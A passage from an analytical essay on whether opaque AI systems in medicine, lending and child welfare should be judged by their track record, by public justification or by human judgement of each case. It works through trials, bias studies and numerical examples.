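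The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had planned to judge AI-supported screening no worse than standard screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so it narrowly passed. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance.

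Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures and interval cancer rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Some of that difference may not be a benefit, because some cancers that screening finds would never have made the woman ill.

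Because the trial assigned women to procedures at random, it is strong evidence that AI-supported screening finds more cancers in this setting without more false alarms. It tested radiologists working with software, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone. Detection rates also don't show how many deaths AI-supported screening prevents.

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, supports a more limited conclusion. It tested MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). The system worked through simulated cases step by step, requesting information and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was right in 83% of 304 difficult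 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These large differences are good evidence that the system can diagnose written cases better than individual physicians can. But the study did not include teams of specialists, whom a hospital might well call in for such hard cases. Real patients also forget symptoms, refuse tests and get worse while waiting for results. As EconoTimes notes, the simulation can't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a prospective study at a Boston hospital that would come closer to showing this. Another study in *Science* tested OpenAI's o1 model on cases that included real ones from an emergency department, and that model also outperformed physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops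 physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends treating such models as sources of second opinions until prospective studies confirm their value.

Ana's lender would struggle to assemble even a modest record for its refusals. When screening misses a cancer, the woman often falls ill later, so researchers can count the misses. But a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It could find out how often such applicants repay by lending to a small random sample of those below its threshold, at some cost to itself. Unless it does something like this, its estimate that 58 in 100 applicants like Ana would repay rests largely on data from people it chose to lend to.

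### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a hospital has to decide which of 10,000 patients need treatment. An opaque model errs in 5% of cases and a readable one in 8%, so the opaque model makes 500 errors and the readable one 800. If the hospital insists on a model that can give reasons, it makes 300 more errors. People who defend that choice have to say what the 300 patients get in return, and a clear explanation of the mistake is not much of an answer. (The example assumes that the readable model really is worse. If a readable model is just as accurate, this argument gives no reason to choose the opaque one.)

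Now suppose that 1,000 of the patients belong to a group that rarely appears in the training data, and that the opaque model makes 150 of its 500 errors on them. The readable model still has an 8% error rate, both in this group and among the other patients.

| | Opaque model | Readable model | Readable for the group, opaque for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1,000 | 150 errors (15%) | 80 errors (8%) | 80 errors (8%) |
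| Other 9,000 | 350 errors (3.9%) | 720 errors (8%) | 350 errors (3.9%) |
| Everyone | 500 errors (5%) | 800 errors (8%) | 430 errors (4.3%) |

Overall, the opaque model still errs in 5% of cases and makes 300 fewer errors than the other model, and a patient who didn't know whether they were in the group would still want the hospital to use it. But it now raises the risk of an error for each member of the group by seven percentage points, from 8% to 15%, while lowering the risk for each of the other patients by only about four. If what matters is whether any individual could reasonably reject the arrangement, as in the test that Vredenburgh takes from Scanlon, the group's members have a stronger complaint than anyone else, even though the opaque model makes fewer errors in total.

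The last column shows that someone who cares only about the number of errors should object as well. Using the readable model for the group and the opaque one for everyone else leads to 430 errors, fewer than either model alone, and nobody does worse than they would under the other model. So the overall figure of 5%, though correct, was a poor guide to what the hospital should do. Using different models for different people raises other problems, especially if the group is an ethnic one. The hospital also has to be able to tell who belongs to the group.

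Audits by group are the obvious remedy, and the Swedish researchers reported their results by age and breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Screening with AI still misses a larger share of cancers in these women than in other women, but a smaller share than ordinary screening would. They are therefore in a different position from the invented group, who would be better off without the opaque model. An audit that compared groups only with each other would not show this difference.

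Audits work less well for small groups. Among 100 patients, an error rate of 15% instead of 5% means about fifteen errors instead of five, which an auditor would probably notice. Among 20 patients, it means about three instead of one, which could easily be due to chance. Auditors also have to think of a group before they can check it, and a readable model might help by suggesting which groups to check.

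### When conditions change

Developers usually estimate a model's reliability by testing it on past cases held back from training. As Huang and Grote explain, opacity makes no difference to this test, but the result carries over to new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Populations change, and a model may have relied on an incidental feature of its training data that is missing elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

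Following a model's recommendations can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was right because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed intensive care, it might have sent these patients home, and the prediction would no longer have been true.

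London takes the case to show that a hospital should use a model only for the decision on which researchers have tested it. Predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who gets intensive care. That seems right, but a trial of the second task might have revealed the problem through patients' deaths. Doctors who could read the model would have had a chance to spot its odd treatment of asthma before the trial. So even people who judge systems only by results can have a reason to value readability.

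The usual reply to changing conditions is to monitor the model's errors. How well this works depends on how soon anyone learns that a recommendation was wrong. Suppose a hospital's model handles 200 cases a week and its error rate rises from 5% to 8%. In the first week the hospital should expect about 16 errors instead of 10, which could be bad luck. Over four weeks it should expect 64 instead of 40, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be bad luck. But this assumes that the hospital learns of each error immediately. In the Swedish trial, the last women joined in December 2022, and the interval cancer results did not appear until January 2026. Borrowers can also take years to default.

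Huang and Grote mention methods for detecting unusual inputs, which can give an earlier warning because they don't depend on outcomes. These methods would help if Ana's lender suddenly received many applications from an unfamiliar kind of worker. They would be less useful if applicants looked the same on paper but a recession had made them less likely to repay. Retraining is a further difficulty because a model's record covers only the version that was tested. A firm that changes its model every few weeks can't run a three-year trial each time, so it needs another way to show that each new version is at least as good as the last.

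### Many cases and one decision

Even a perfect record under stable conditions describes only a class of cases. The hospital knows that about 500 of its 10,000 recommendations are wrong, but it doesn't know which ones. Each patient also belongs to many classes. For someone in the group of 1,000, the overall error rate of 5% and the group's rate of 15% are both correct, and a narrower class might have a rate of 2% or 40%. The cases in a narrower class resemble the patient more closely, but there are fewer of them, and a narrow enough class has no past cases to rely on.

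Defenders of the view can reply that recommendations with reasons have the same problem. A doctor who recommends surgery because a lump has an irregular edge relies on what such lumps have usually turned out to be. London adds that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, so doctors regularly have to guess how far the results apply. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks giving a reason turns a generalisation into knowledge about an individual.

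The argument works less well for Ana's cleared debt, because nobody needs statistics about other borrowers to see that her file is wrong. People who judge a system by its record can welcome a correction, since better data should make the model more reliable. But the model's record alone gave the lender no reason to look at her file in particular, so the lender would still have to let applicants check their data.

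### Choosing what counts as an error

Counting errors requires deciding what the right answer is. Huang and Grote point out that institutions often care about things nobody can measure directly, such as health needs, so developers train models on a substitute, such as health costs. A model can predict the substitute almost perfectly and still do badly at what the institution wanted. Testing it on more cases won't reveal the problem if the tests use the same substitute.

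Choosing between models also requires a judgment about how serious different errors are. Suppose that, among the 10,000 patients, the opaque model's 500 errors consist of 200 missed illnesses and 300 false alarms, while the readable model's 800 consist of 100 missed illnesses and 700 false alarms. If a missed illness is as bad as *w* false alarms, the total harm is 200*w* + 300 for the opaque model and 100*w* + 700 for the readable one. The two are equal when *w* = 4. If *w* is greater than 4, the hospital should choose the readable model, although it makes 300 more errors. Testing cannot determine *w*, because *w* depends on what matters to the patients.

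People who favour a proven record can reply that the public should make these choices openly, before anyone measures performance. A health service could ask patients how to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms, publish the answer, and then choose the model that does best by that standard. This is a sensible division of labour, and London's proposal to validate each system for a specified task already partly provides it. It also narrows the disagreement with Lazar and Binns, because the institution has to give the public its reasons for the target and the weights, even if it can't explain the model. In lending, a private firm could no longer set a threshold by its own profits alone.

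## The view that the decision must be justified, however it was reached

A published target and a good record don't show that a particular decision is right. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to rank patients who need a kidney, and a patient called Tom, ranked near the bottom, asks why. The hospital could tell him that its model is usually right, or that certain entries in his file lowered his score, but neither answer shows that he belongs there. Babic and colleagues, who describe the case, hold that the hospital owes Tom normative reasons for his place in the queue, whether or not the model's ranking was based on them.

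### Tom's place in the queue

To justify the ranking, the hospital would have to compare Tom with the other patients. It would consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to work, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he might gain. It might also hold that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences. Staff could do all of this without examining how the model produced the ranking.

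Babic and colleagues test the idea on an extreme example, in which 100 patients are waiting for an operation. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking, but a rule that the sickest go first might produce it. Someone defending the ranking would have to explain why urgency outweighs the extra years that the younger patients would gain, and show that patients in such poor health would survive the operation. This defence might well fail, but it would address the ranking itself, which is what needs to be justified.

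The hospital could also say that it drew lots. Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, though not for organs in ordinary circumstances. In Tom's case, the claim would not be believable given the outcome alone, because a fair draw would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

Babic and colleagues compare their view to appeals in American federal courts. Appeal judges generally accept the trial court's findings of fact and ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. They don't investigate whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe, and this exception matters more than they suggest. The defendant would have a complaint even if the bribed judge wrote an excellent opinion. An opaque model may contain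 something equally improper, and nobody would know to look for it.

### The red sports car

A simple, fully transparent program for allocating organs might weigh all the right factors correctly, but cut a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone could understand this program, and understanding it would make them trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it.

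The example supports that conclusion, but it also shows why transparency is useful, since people can object to the rule about cars only if they can see it. Suppose an opaque model had learned the same quirk, and 10 of 1,000 patients drove red sports cars. If five of them would normally have received an organ, and the quirk meant the group received half an organ fewer on average, no audit of outcomes would detect the difference. The hospital could probably also find a respectable reason for each driver's low place, since most people in a long queue have something that counts against them.

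Babic and colleagues also claim that trust doesn't require understanding. Like London, they support this partly with the example of drugs. They add that an explanation can be irrelevant to the decision at hand. If a model predicts when a patient will die, the doctor has to decide whether to tell the patient, and knowing how the model arrived at the prediction would not help.

### Predicting costs instead of needs

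Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers could inspect the program unusually well because they had its inputs, the quantity its developers had trained it to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients.

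The program predicted the cost of future care. Among patients at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A program can therefore predict costs accurately and still understate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

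If the extra help should go to the sickest patients, many of the program's selections were wrong. But perhaps it should go to the patients who would gain most from it. Health systems assume that these are the same people, but they may not be. If patients with higher expected costs also had higher expected benefit, the original selections might have been right. The study measured how ill patients were, not how much each would gain, so it can't rule this out. Even someone who knew every line of the program would have to work out whether need or benefit should count.

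But inspecting the program did help. The researchers found the disparity by comparing scores with illness, and they knew what to change because they knew that the program predicted costs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained a version to predict a mixture of costs and health, which reduced the bias on one measure by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to HealthExec.

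### A second model that writes the argument

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) describe an imaginary system, Justifiable AI, made up of two models. The first is opaque and recommends a treatment. The second takes the recommendation, the facts of the case, some medical theory and a rough idea of the patient's values, and writes one or more arguments for the recommendation.

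Muralidharan and colleagues want the patient to have a valid chain of reasoning that leads to the recommendation, whether or not the model that made the recommendation followed it. They take the idea partly from a program that identifies birds. One model names the species in a photograph. Another then writes a sentence explaining why the bird is, say, a western grebe, using general facts about the species and a description of the photograph. The features the sentence mentions may have played no part in the identification.

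In the main example, Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter, who is due in six months. The first model recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of a longer life. The second model generates an argument that chemotherapy would give her only six more months, which would be moderately unpleasant. Alice replies that six months is exactly what she wants, so she and her doctor reject the recommendation. The argument helped her because she could see which assumption about her values was false.

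Defenders of Justifiable AI also describe a case in which the doctor makes the mistake. Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but with nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor, Susan, favours treatment because most patients would accept these side effects. The system recommends palliative care. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he would see little point in living if he couldn't enjoy eating with his community. Susan recorded his background in her notes but overlooked what it meant for this choice, and Dave hasn't clearly made the connection either.

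If the system gives no reasons, Susan can't tell whether its recommendation is wrong or she has missed something, in which case it is probably right. She knows that the system is more reliable than she is, but she has checked her own reasoning and found nothing wrong. A transparent system would show her that Dave's ethnic group contributed to the recommendation. That sounds like discrimination, so she and Dave might reject good advice, even though his ethnicity was a proxy for his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. Justifiable AI would give the reason that treatment would take away Dave's pleasure in food, and Susan would see that she had missed this.

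The example works because Dave can confirm the argument. The system has data on his background but not his tastes, so the second model's argument rests on a guess that someone from his community cares a great deal about food. For a man with the same background who was indifferent to food, the model might produce the same recommendation and argument, and both would be wrong. Susan should therefore ask Dave whether the argument is true of him. A good doctor who learned that ethnicity had affected the recommendation might have asked him something similar, but the argument makes it easier to know what to ask.

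### When a better system disagrees

Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument. A critic of Justifiable AI would say that when they disagree, people should follow A and ignore B's argument. Its defenders answer that this depends on what the argument contains, because even though A is usually right, B's argument may include a fact that shows A is wrong in this case.

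That is correct in principle, and it is possible to work out how good B's argument would have to be. Assume that each case has only two possible answers and that the systems' errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the results would on average be:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 792 | 198 |
| A wrong | 8 | 2 |

The systems disagree in 206 cases, and A is right in 198 of them, or about 96%. So before anyone reads B's argument, the odds are about 25 to 1 that A is right. The argument should change a reader's mind only if an argument that good is more than about 25 times as likely to appear when A is wrong as when A is right.

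People could easily overestimate how often they meet this standard. Suppose Susan accepts every sound argument from B and rejects nine out of ten bad ones. She rightly switches to B in the 8 cases where A is wrong, but she also wrongly switches in about 20 of the 198 cases where A is right. She makes about 22 errors in total, compared with 10 if she had always followed A. Her position is worse if both systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If B is right in only half of the cases that A gets wrong, the odds against B in a disagreement rise to 39 to 1.

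Some arguments pass the test. Imagine that A recommends refusing Ana's loan, while B recommends lending and attaches a receipt showing that she paid a debt her file wrongly lists as unpaid. People hardly ever have genuine receipts for debts they still owe, so this one easily overcomes odds of 25 to 1. The loan officer can also check the receipt without trusting B. But B could praise almost any applicant's character, whether or not they would repay, so a paragraph about Ana's good character should hardly affect the officer's decision.

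### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

The second model writes an argument whether or not the first model's recommendation is right. A fluent argument may persuade people to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught. The defenders of Justifiable AI acknowledge this risk and give three replies.

First, they say that whether an argument justifies a decision is a separate question from whether people can tell that it does. This is true, just as a proof can be valid even if its readers can't follow it. But a hospital deciding whether to install such a system needs to know how its doctors will respond to good and bad arguments, and only experiments can show that.

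Their second reply is that nobody has to choose between reliability and justification. A hospital could attach the second model to system A, and then only about 10 recommendations in 1,000 would come with an argument for a wrong answer. This design is sensible and avoids most of B's problem, but it may create another, because a doctor who has read several hundred good arguments in a row may not look very hard for the next bad one.

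Third, they argue that people are even worse at producing sound arguments than at finding mistakes in other people's, which is why academics have peer review. They also expect arguments for wrong answers to be worse on average, because a defence of a wrong decision has to contain a false claim or a bad inference, or leave out something important, and an expert reader could catch the flaw. They cite evidence that language models make more things up when asked to defend falsehoods.

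False claims are easier to catch than omissions, as the defenders' own example of a bank shows. Sam, who is Black, has a credit score of 680. The bank's system recommends rejecting his application, and the second model's explanation is that his score is below 720 and his income is in a certain bracket. A bank could reasonably use that standard. But this system typically rejects white applicants in Sam's position only if they score below 660, which would also be a reasonable standard. Every statement in the explanation is true, but it omits the lower cutoff for white applicants, and a banker who reads one application at a time would find nothing wrong.

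The defenders propose auditing the justifications for consistency. This would work if the second model always named the threshold the system had applied. But it might cite Sam's score in one letter, a second applicant's short work history in another and a third applicant's debts in the next, without any of the letters contradicting each other. Auditors would do better to compare how often Black and white applicants with the same score and income got loans, which requires neither the justifications nor access to the model's workings.

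The defenders also claim that a biased system need not make the bank's procedure unfair. Suppose a banker requires a score of 700 from everyone, while the system secretly requires 710 from Indian applicants. If the system recommended rejecting an Indian applicant with 705, the banker would notice that this broke the bank's standard and would lend anyway. On this account, the banker's reasons determine whether the procedure is fair. That is plausible if she holds a standard of her own and checks each recommendation against it, but the check offers little protection if she learned the standard from the system's arguments.

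### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, would also leave the model closed, but they ask the institution to justify the whole system instead of each case. The institution would have to publish the system's goals, how its developers turned those goals into something measurable, and how well the system performs. It would also have to prove that it applies the same model to everyone.

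Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor has to disclose, among other things, that it treated wrongly admitting a terrorist as no worse than wrongly turning away a fan, and that it trained the system to make as few errors as possible. If one person in a crowd of 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody makes one error and is 99.998% accurate. A system that catches the terrorist but stops 50 innocent fans makes 50 errors, so it is worse by the vendor's measure. Security experts could see from the disclosure that this is absurd, without knowing anything about how the system recognises a face.

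Loi and colleagues argue that if a system's design is justified and the institution applies it consistently, all the resulting decisions are just, including those based on mistaken predictions. They take this from Rawls, who held that people's shares are just when they result from just institutions. Suppose a hospital allocates a scarce treatment at random but makes an exception for the head physician's son. The exception is arbitrary, and if the hospital made one for everybody who wanted one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose. For similar reasons, Loi and colleagues want institutions to announce and justify any retraining that changes a model used for important decisions.

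This gives Ana a better answer than a good record alone would. If the threshold is fair and the lender applies it to everyone, she can't complain merely because she would have repaid. The argument is less convincing if her file still lists a debt she has cleared. The lender has applied its model to her file as it does to everyone's, so a narrow requirement of consistency doesn't help her. Loi and colleagues could answer that impartial treatment includes getting the facts right, as it does in a court.

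### Reconstructing the system's own reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) agree that people need reasons for individual recommendations, but they want the system's motivating reasons, the information that actually contributed to its output. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend describing AI systems as having such reasons against doubts like Taylor's.

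Baum and colleagues describe a manager called Herbert who is filling a senior post. He has put April, a Black woman, among his top three candidates because of her experience, her grades and a useful foreign language. The company's system, which a trustworthy body has accredited, leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he can't properly bear responsibility for the result.

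If Herbert had the system's reasons, he could find the source of the disagreement. He and the system may differ over a fact that he can check, such as how much relevant experience April has, or they may agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle the matter instead. But a track record is often hard to establish in hiring, because it is hard to tell whether a manager or a system has picked the best applicant.

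In Herbert's case, Justifiable AI could hide discrimination. If the system marked April down because of her race, a faithful reconstruction would reveal it, but a second model designed to produce a good argument might instead give Herbert the reason that she would probably leave soon. In Dave's case, the faithful reconstruction is the danger, because it would mention his ethnicity and might lead him to reject good advice. An institution with both kinds of information could compare them. A large gap between the two would not prove that the decision was wrong, but it would help staff decide what to investigate.

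### Who should write the justification?

Savulescu co-wrote both the paper that introduced Justifiable AI and a paper with Babic and Cohen that takes a different position on automation. Babic and colleagues hold that people should in general write justifications themselves, at least for now. A model can learn which moral principles most people accept, but the majority can be wrong, as it was where most people supported slavery. Babic and colleagues leave open whether justifications should ever be automated.

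The two positions are compatible if the second model only drafts the reasons. Someone at the institution would then check the draft, decide whether the reasons are good, and take responsibility for them. This would be consistent with *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a set of proposals for Singapore, which suggests judging medical AI tools that nobody can explain by whether they can be justified.

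Writing justifications takes time, and Babic and colleagues don't demand one for every output. They think justifying individual trades by a high-speed trading program would make no sense, but a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to a justification. In many cases between these two, people could apply for one. Babic and colleagues value giving justifications partly because it commits the institution to a claim that others can challenge, and partly because it makes people stop and think. It can also show respect for someone whose needs will go unmet. They reject justifications that serve only to keep people quiet.

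Ana's loan probably falls in the middle group. If she applied for a justification, the officer would have to say why a 42% risk of default is a good enough reason to refuse her, given what the loan is worth to her. The officer could start from a draft by a second model, but would have to be willing to give the same reason to the next applicant in Ana's position.

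## The view that a person must judge each case

A loan officer who promises to treat the next applicant in Ana's position the same way has to know what her position is. It might include her new job, the debt she has cleared, or a sick parent who has just moved in with her. People who hold that a person must judge each case think that, whatever list the lender draws up beforehand, someone will eventually apply whose case depends on something missing from it. They also think that neither a good record nor a good general justification makes up for this.

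### Why rules run out

Aristotle noticed that laws have to be general, and that cases arise which the lawgiver didn't foresee. He thought a judge should then decide as the lawgiver would have done if present. He called this equity, and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. He attributed such gaps to the subject matter rather than careless drafting, because on some matters, including human behaviour, "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms" (quoted in Binns, 2019, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*). The ability to get such cases right is part of practical wisdom. Wood and Rebera describe this as a skill for handling what resists precise rules, such as telling courage from recklessness or choosing between two courses of action that each have merit.

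*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) gives a well-known modern version of the argument. On this account, a kind person can reliably tell what a situation requires. If an action will upset somebody, gentleness counts against it, but the important fact may be that somebody else has a right to have it done. A code could try to rank feelings and rights, but McDowell thinks that, however subtle the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong even to the person who wrote it, though they hadn't changed their mind about anything. A good person is guided by seeing which fact matters most in the particular case. For example, someone who misses a party to comfort a friend has seen that the friend's trouble matters more that night, but a rule that always ranked friendship above pleasure would sometimes be wrong.

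McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the worry that such judgement is guesswork. A pupil learns to keep adding 2, gets everything right up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. No finite run of correct answers could have ruled this out. People nearly always go on correctly, and McDowell's explanation is that they share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of what resembles what, rather than that a rule operates mechanically in their minds. If even arithmetic depends on this, a moral judgement can be correct without a formula behind it.

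Studies of officials and advisers make their judgement look less subtle. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts a 1943 study in which university counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students. Although the counsellors had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions, they did slightly worse than a formula that used only school rank and an aptitude score. Those two measures explained 31% of the variation in the students' grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions, so the counsellors relied on them too heavily and made no systematic use of the other information.

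These findings count against the view that experience makes people good at forecasting. They are less relevant to McDowell, who was writing about what to do rather than what will happen. A decision tree can also match nearly all of a judge's decisions and still miss the few that required judgement.

### From rules to examples

Wood and Rebera use "naked soldier" cases to apply the argument to opaque systems. A targeting system correctly identifies an enemy soldier whom the laws of war allow its user to attack, but the soldier is taking a bath or lying in the sun. Many people feel that this matters in deciding whether to shoot. Nobody could train the system on every such circumstance, whereas a human can be stopped by something they were not looking for. Wood and Rebera add that nobody can codify this capacity, since developers would probably have coded it into the systems already if anyone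 could.

The lack of a rule is poor evidence that a system can't learn to do something. Programmers could not write down rules for recognising a face, but systems learned to do it from examples. McDowell's account of moral education even suggests that people normally learn morality this way. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then handles new cases without having learned a universal principle.

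McDowell was attacking the idea of a principle that someone could state and use as a premise, and nobody can do that with the millions of numbers in a trained model. A defender of Wood and Rebera might still call the model an extremely long rule. But if any mechanism that produces answers counts as a code, a brain may count as one too, and their argument would rule out human judgement as well as artificial judgement.

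A better argument is that McDowell's pupils can learn from a handful of cases because they already share needs, feelings and a way of life with their teacher. A system without that background might agree with people on every training case and then go wrong on a new one, like a pupil who is told to add 2 and writes 1,004 after 1,000. Whether a given system does this is an empirical question. Testers can try it on unusual cases, but only on those that occur to them.

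A more ordinary obstacle is that developers train systems like the lender's to predict an outcome, such as repayment, not to reach the decision a wise person would have reached. Another is that some outcomes are missing, such as those for applicants the lender refuses. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that a child-protection agency has results only for the cases it investigates.

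The other obstacle is that a system has only the information people give it. Saxena et al. (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, interviewed child-welfare staff who used an assessment based on a child's last 30 days. One consultant described a child who was "doing fine right now", though staff knew a "traumatic trigger" was coming. A system could perhaps learn to allow for such triggers if somebody recorded them. Until then, the consultant knows something the assessment leaves out, which is a good reason to involve the consultant whether or not anyone can codify judgement.

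### Treating someone as an individual

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice. This is the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. A model cannot provide it, because it gives the same output for two people with the same entries in their files, however many entries there are.

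Taken literally, the ideal is too demanding for people as well. A caseworker who set aside everything learned from earlier families would be useless. *Supervising Automated Decisions* offers a more workable standard, under which an assessment is individual if it ignores nothing relevant about the person. A doctor who puts an old but healthy patient on a ventilator meets this standard, even though the doctor relies on characteristics the patient shares with many others. An opaque model fails it when the model leaves out something that matters, and a hurried doctor can fail in the same way.

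Binns also warns that institutions may apply human judgement unevenly. Suppose two applicants have Ana's score and the same good explanation for a bad month. One officer asks about it and lends, while another follows the system's recommendation and refuses. The second applicant is no worse off than under a fully automatic system, but can now complain that the lender treated two similar people differently. If officers tend to question applicants who remind them of themselves, the difference in treatment may follow class or race.

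### A limited supply of judgement

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that even good judges use up during the day. It runs out faster under stress and more slowly with experience, and rest restores it. In their main example, a commander can handle the threats she faces now but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles and save her own judgement for other decisions.

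Wood and Rebera would leave an opaque system switched off by default. They think people should consider using one when they would otherwise run out of the judgement they need for their current and coming tasks. They imagine a meter of this judgement running from 100 down to 0, and say that someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, since otherwise they delegated too much. This is odd advice for a commander, who may need to keep some judgement in reserve for the night. A well-rested radiologist would also be wrong to leave AI support off if it helped to find more cancers, as it did in the Swedish trial. Wood and Rebera therefore need the exception they make for opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes.

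The view that a person must judge each case can't be quite right when judgement is scarce, because someone has to decide which cases get attention. *Sibyl* (2021) reports observations of child-welfare teams in a Colorado county, which made screening decisions after about one to two minutes of discussion. Suppose a team has two hours to discuss 80 referrals, or 90 seconds each. If a system could safely settle the 60 clearest ones, the team could spend six minutes on each of the other 20. But if a family has an unforeseen problem and the system's data has no field for it, the system may classify the case as clear.

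### Bearing the moral weight

The case for human judgement so far has been that it catches mistakes. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people lose something when a machine decides, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as human experts would. A defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who understands what the sentence will mean for their life and who tells them in person. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and considers it part of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply as persons. A judge who only reports an output does not show this respect, and an AI system cannot, because it cannot take responsibility or share human vulnerability.

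Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something too. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of them may start to wonder whether the law should be so harsh. If nobody has to impose the sentence, people may stop asking that question.

The argument is most convincing where one person already has a duty of care to another, as judges and doctors do. It gives Ana little support, since most people do not expect a lender to share the burden of a refusal. Susienka goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A 30% risk of harm to a child is a reason to visit that child. Requiring a human decision also has a drawback if humans are more often wrong. A patient might reasonably give up some recognition for a better chance of survival. Susienka allows for this by claiming a right to a human decision only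 in some high-stakes cases, and says the public should choose those cases after open debate.

One compromise is for the system to recommend and a person to decide. Susienka doubts that this is enough, because officials are under pressure to agree with the system. They may become what the legal scholar Karen Yeung, in a report for the Council of Europe, calls "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame. Even a conscientious official who resists this pressure must combine the recommendation with what they know about the case before they can endorse it as their own judgement, and an opaque system makes that difficult.

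### The grandmother who may count twice

Suppose an opaque system estimates a 30% risk that a child will come to serious harm, and the agency visits every family whose risk is above 20%. The caseworker learns by phone that the child's capable grandmother has moved in, and knows from long experience that this halves the odds of harm.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Halving them gives 3 to 14, which is a risk of 3/17, or about 18%. That is below the threshold, so the caseworker cancels the visit. But perhaps the system used benefit records that list the grandmother at the address, so the 30% already reflects her presence. In that case the caseworker has counted her twice, the risk is still 30%, and a child who may be in danger gets no visit.

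A caseworker who can't tell which is true could average the two figures, weighted by probability. If *q* is the probability that the score already reflects the grandmother, the risk is 0.30*q* + 0.176(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.5 this is about 24%, so the agency should visit. The decision changes only if the risk falls below 20%, which requires *q* to be less than about 0.19. The caseworker would therefore have to be more than 80% sure that the system left the grandmother out, and an opaque system offers little ground for such confidence. The score may also reflect only part of the grandmother's effect, as it would if the system uses school records and the child has missed less school since the grandmother arrived.

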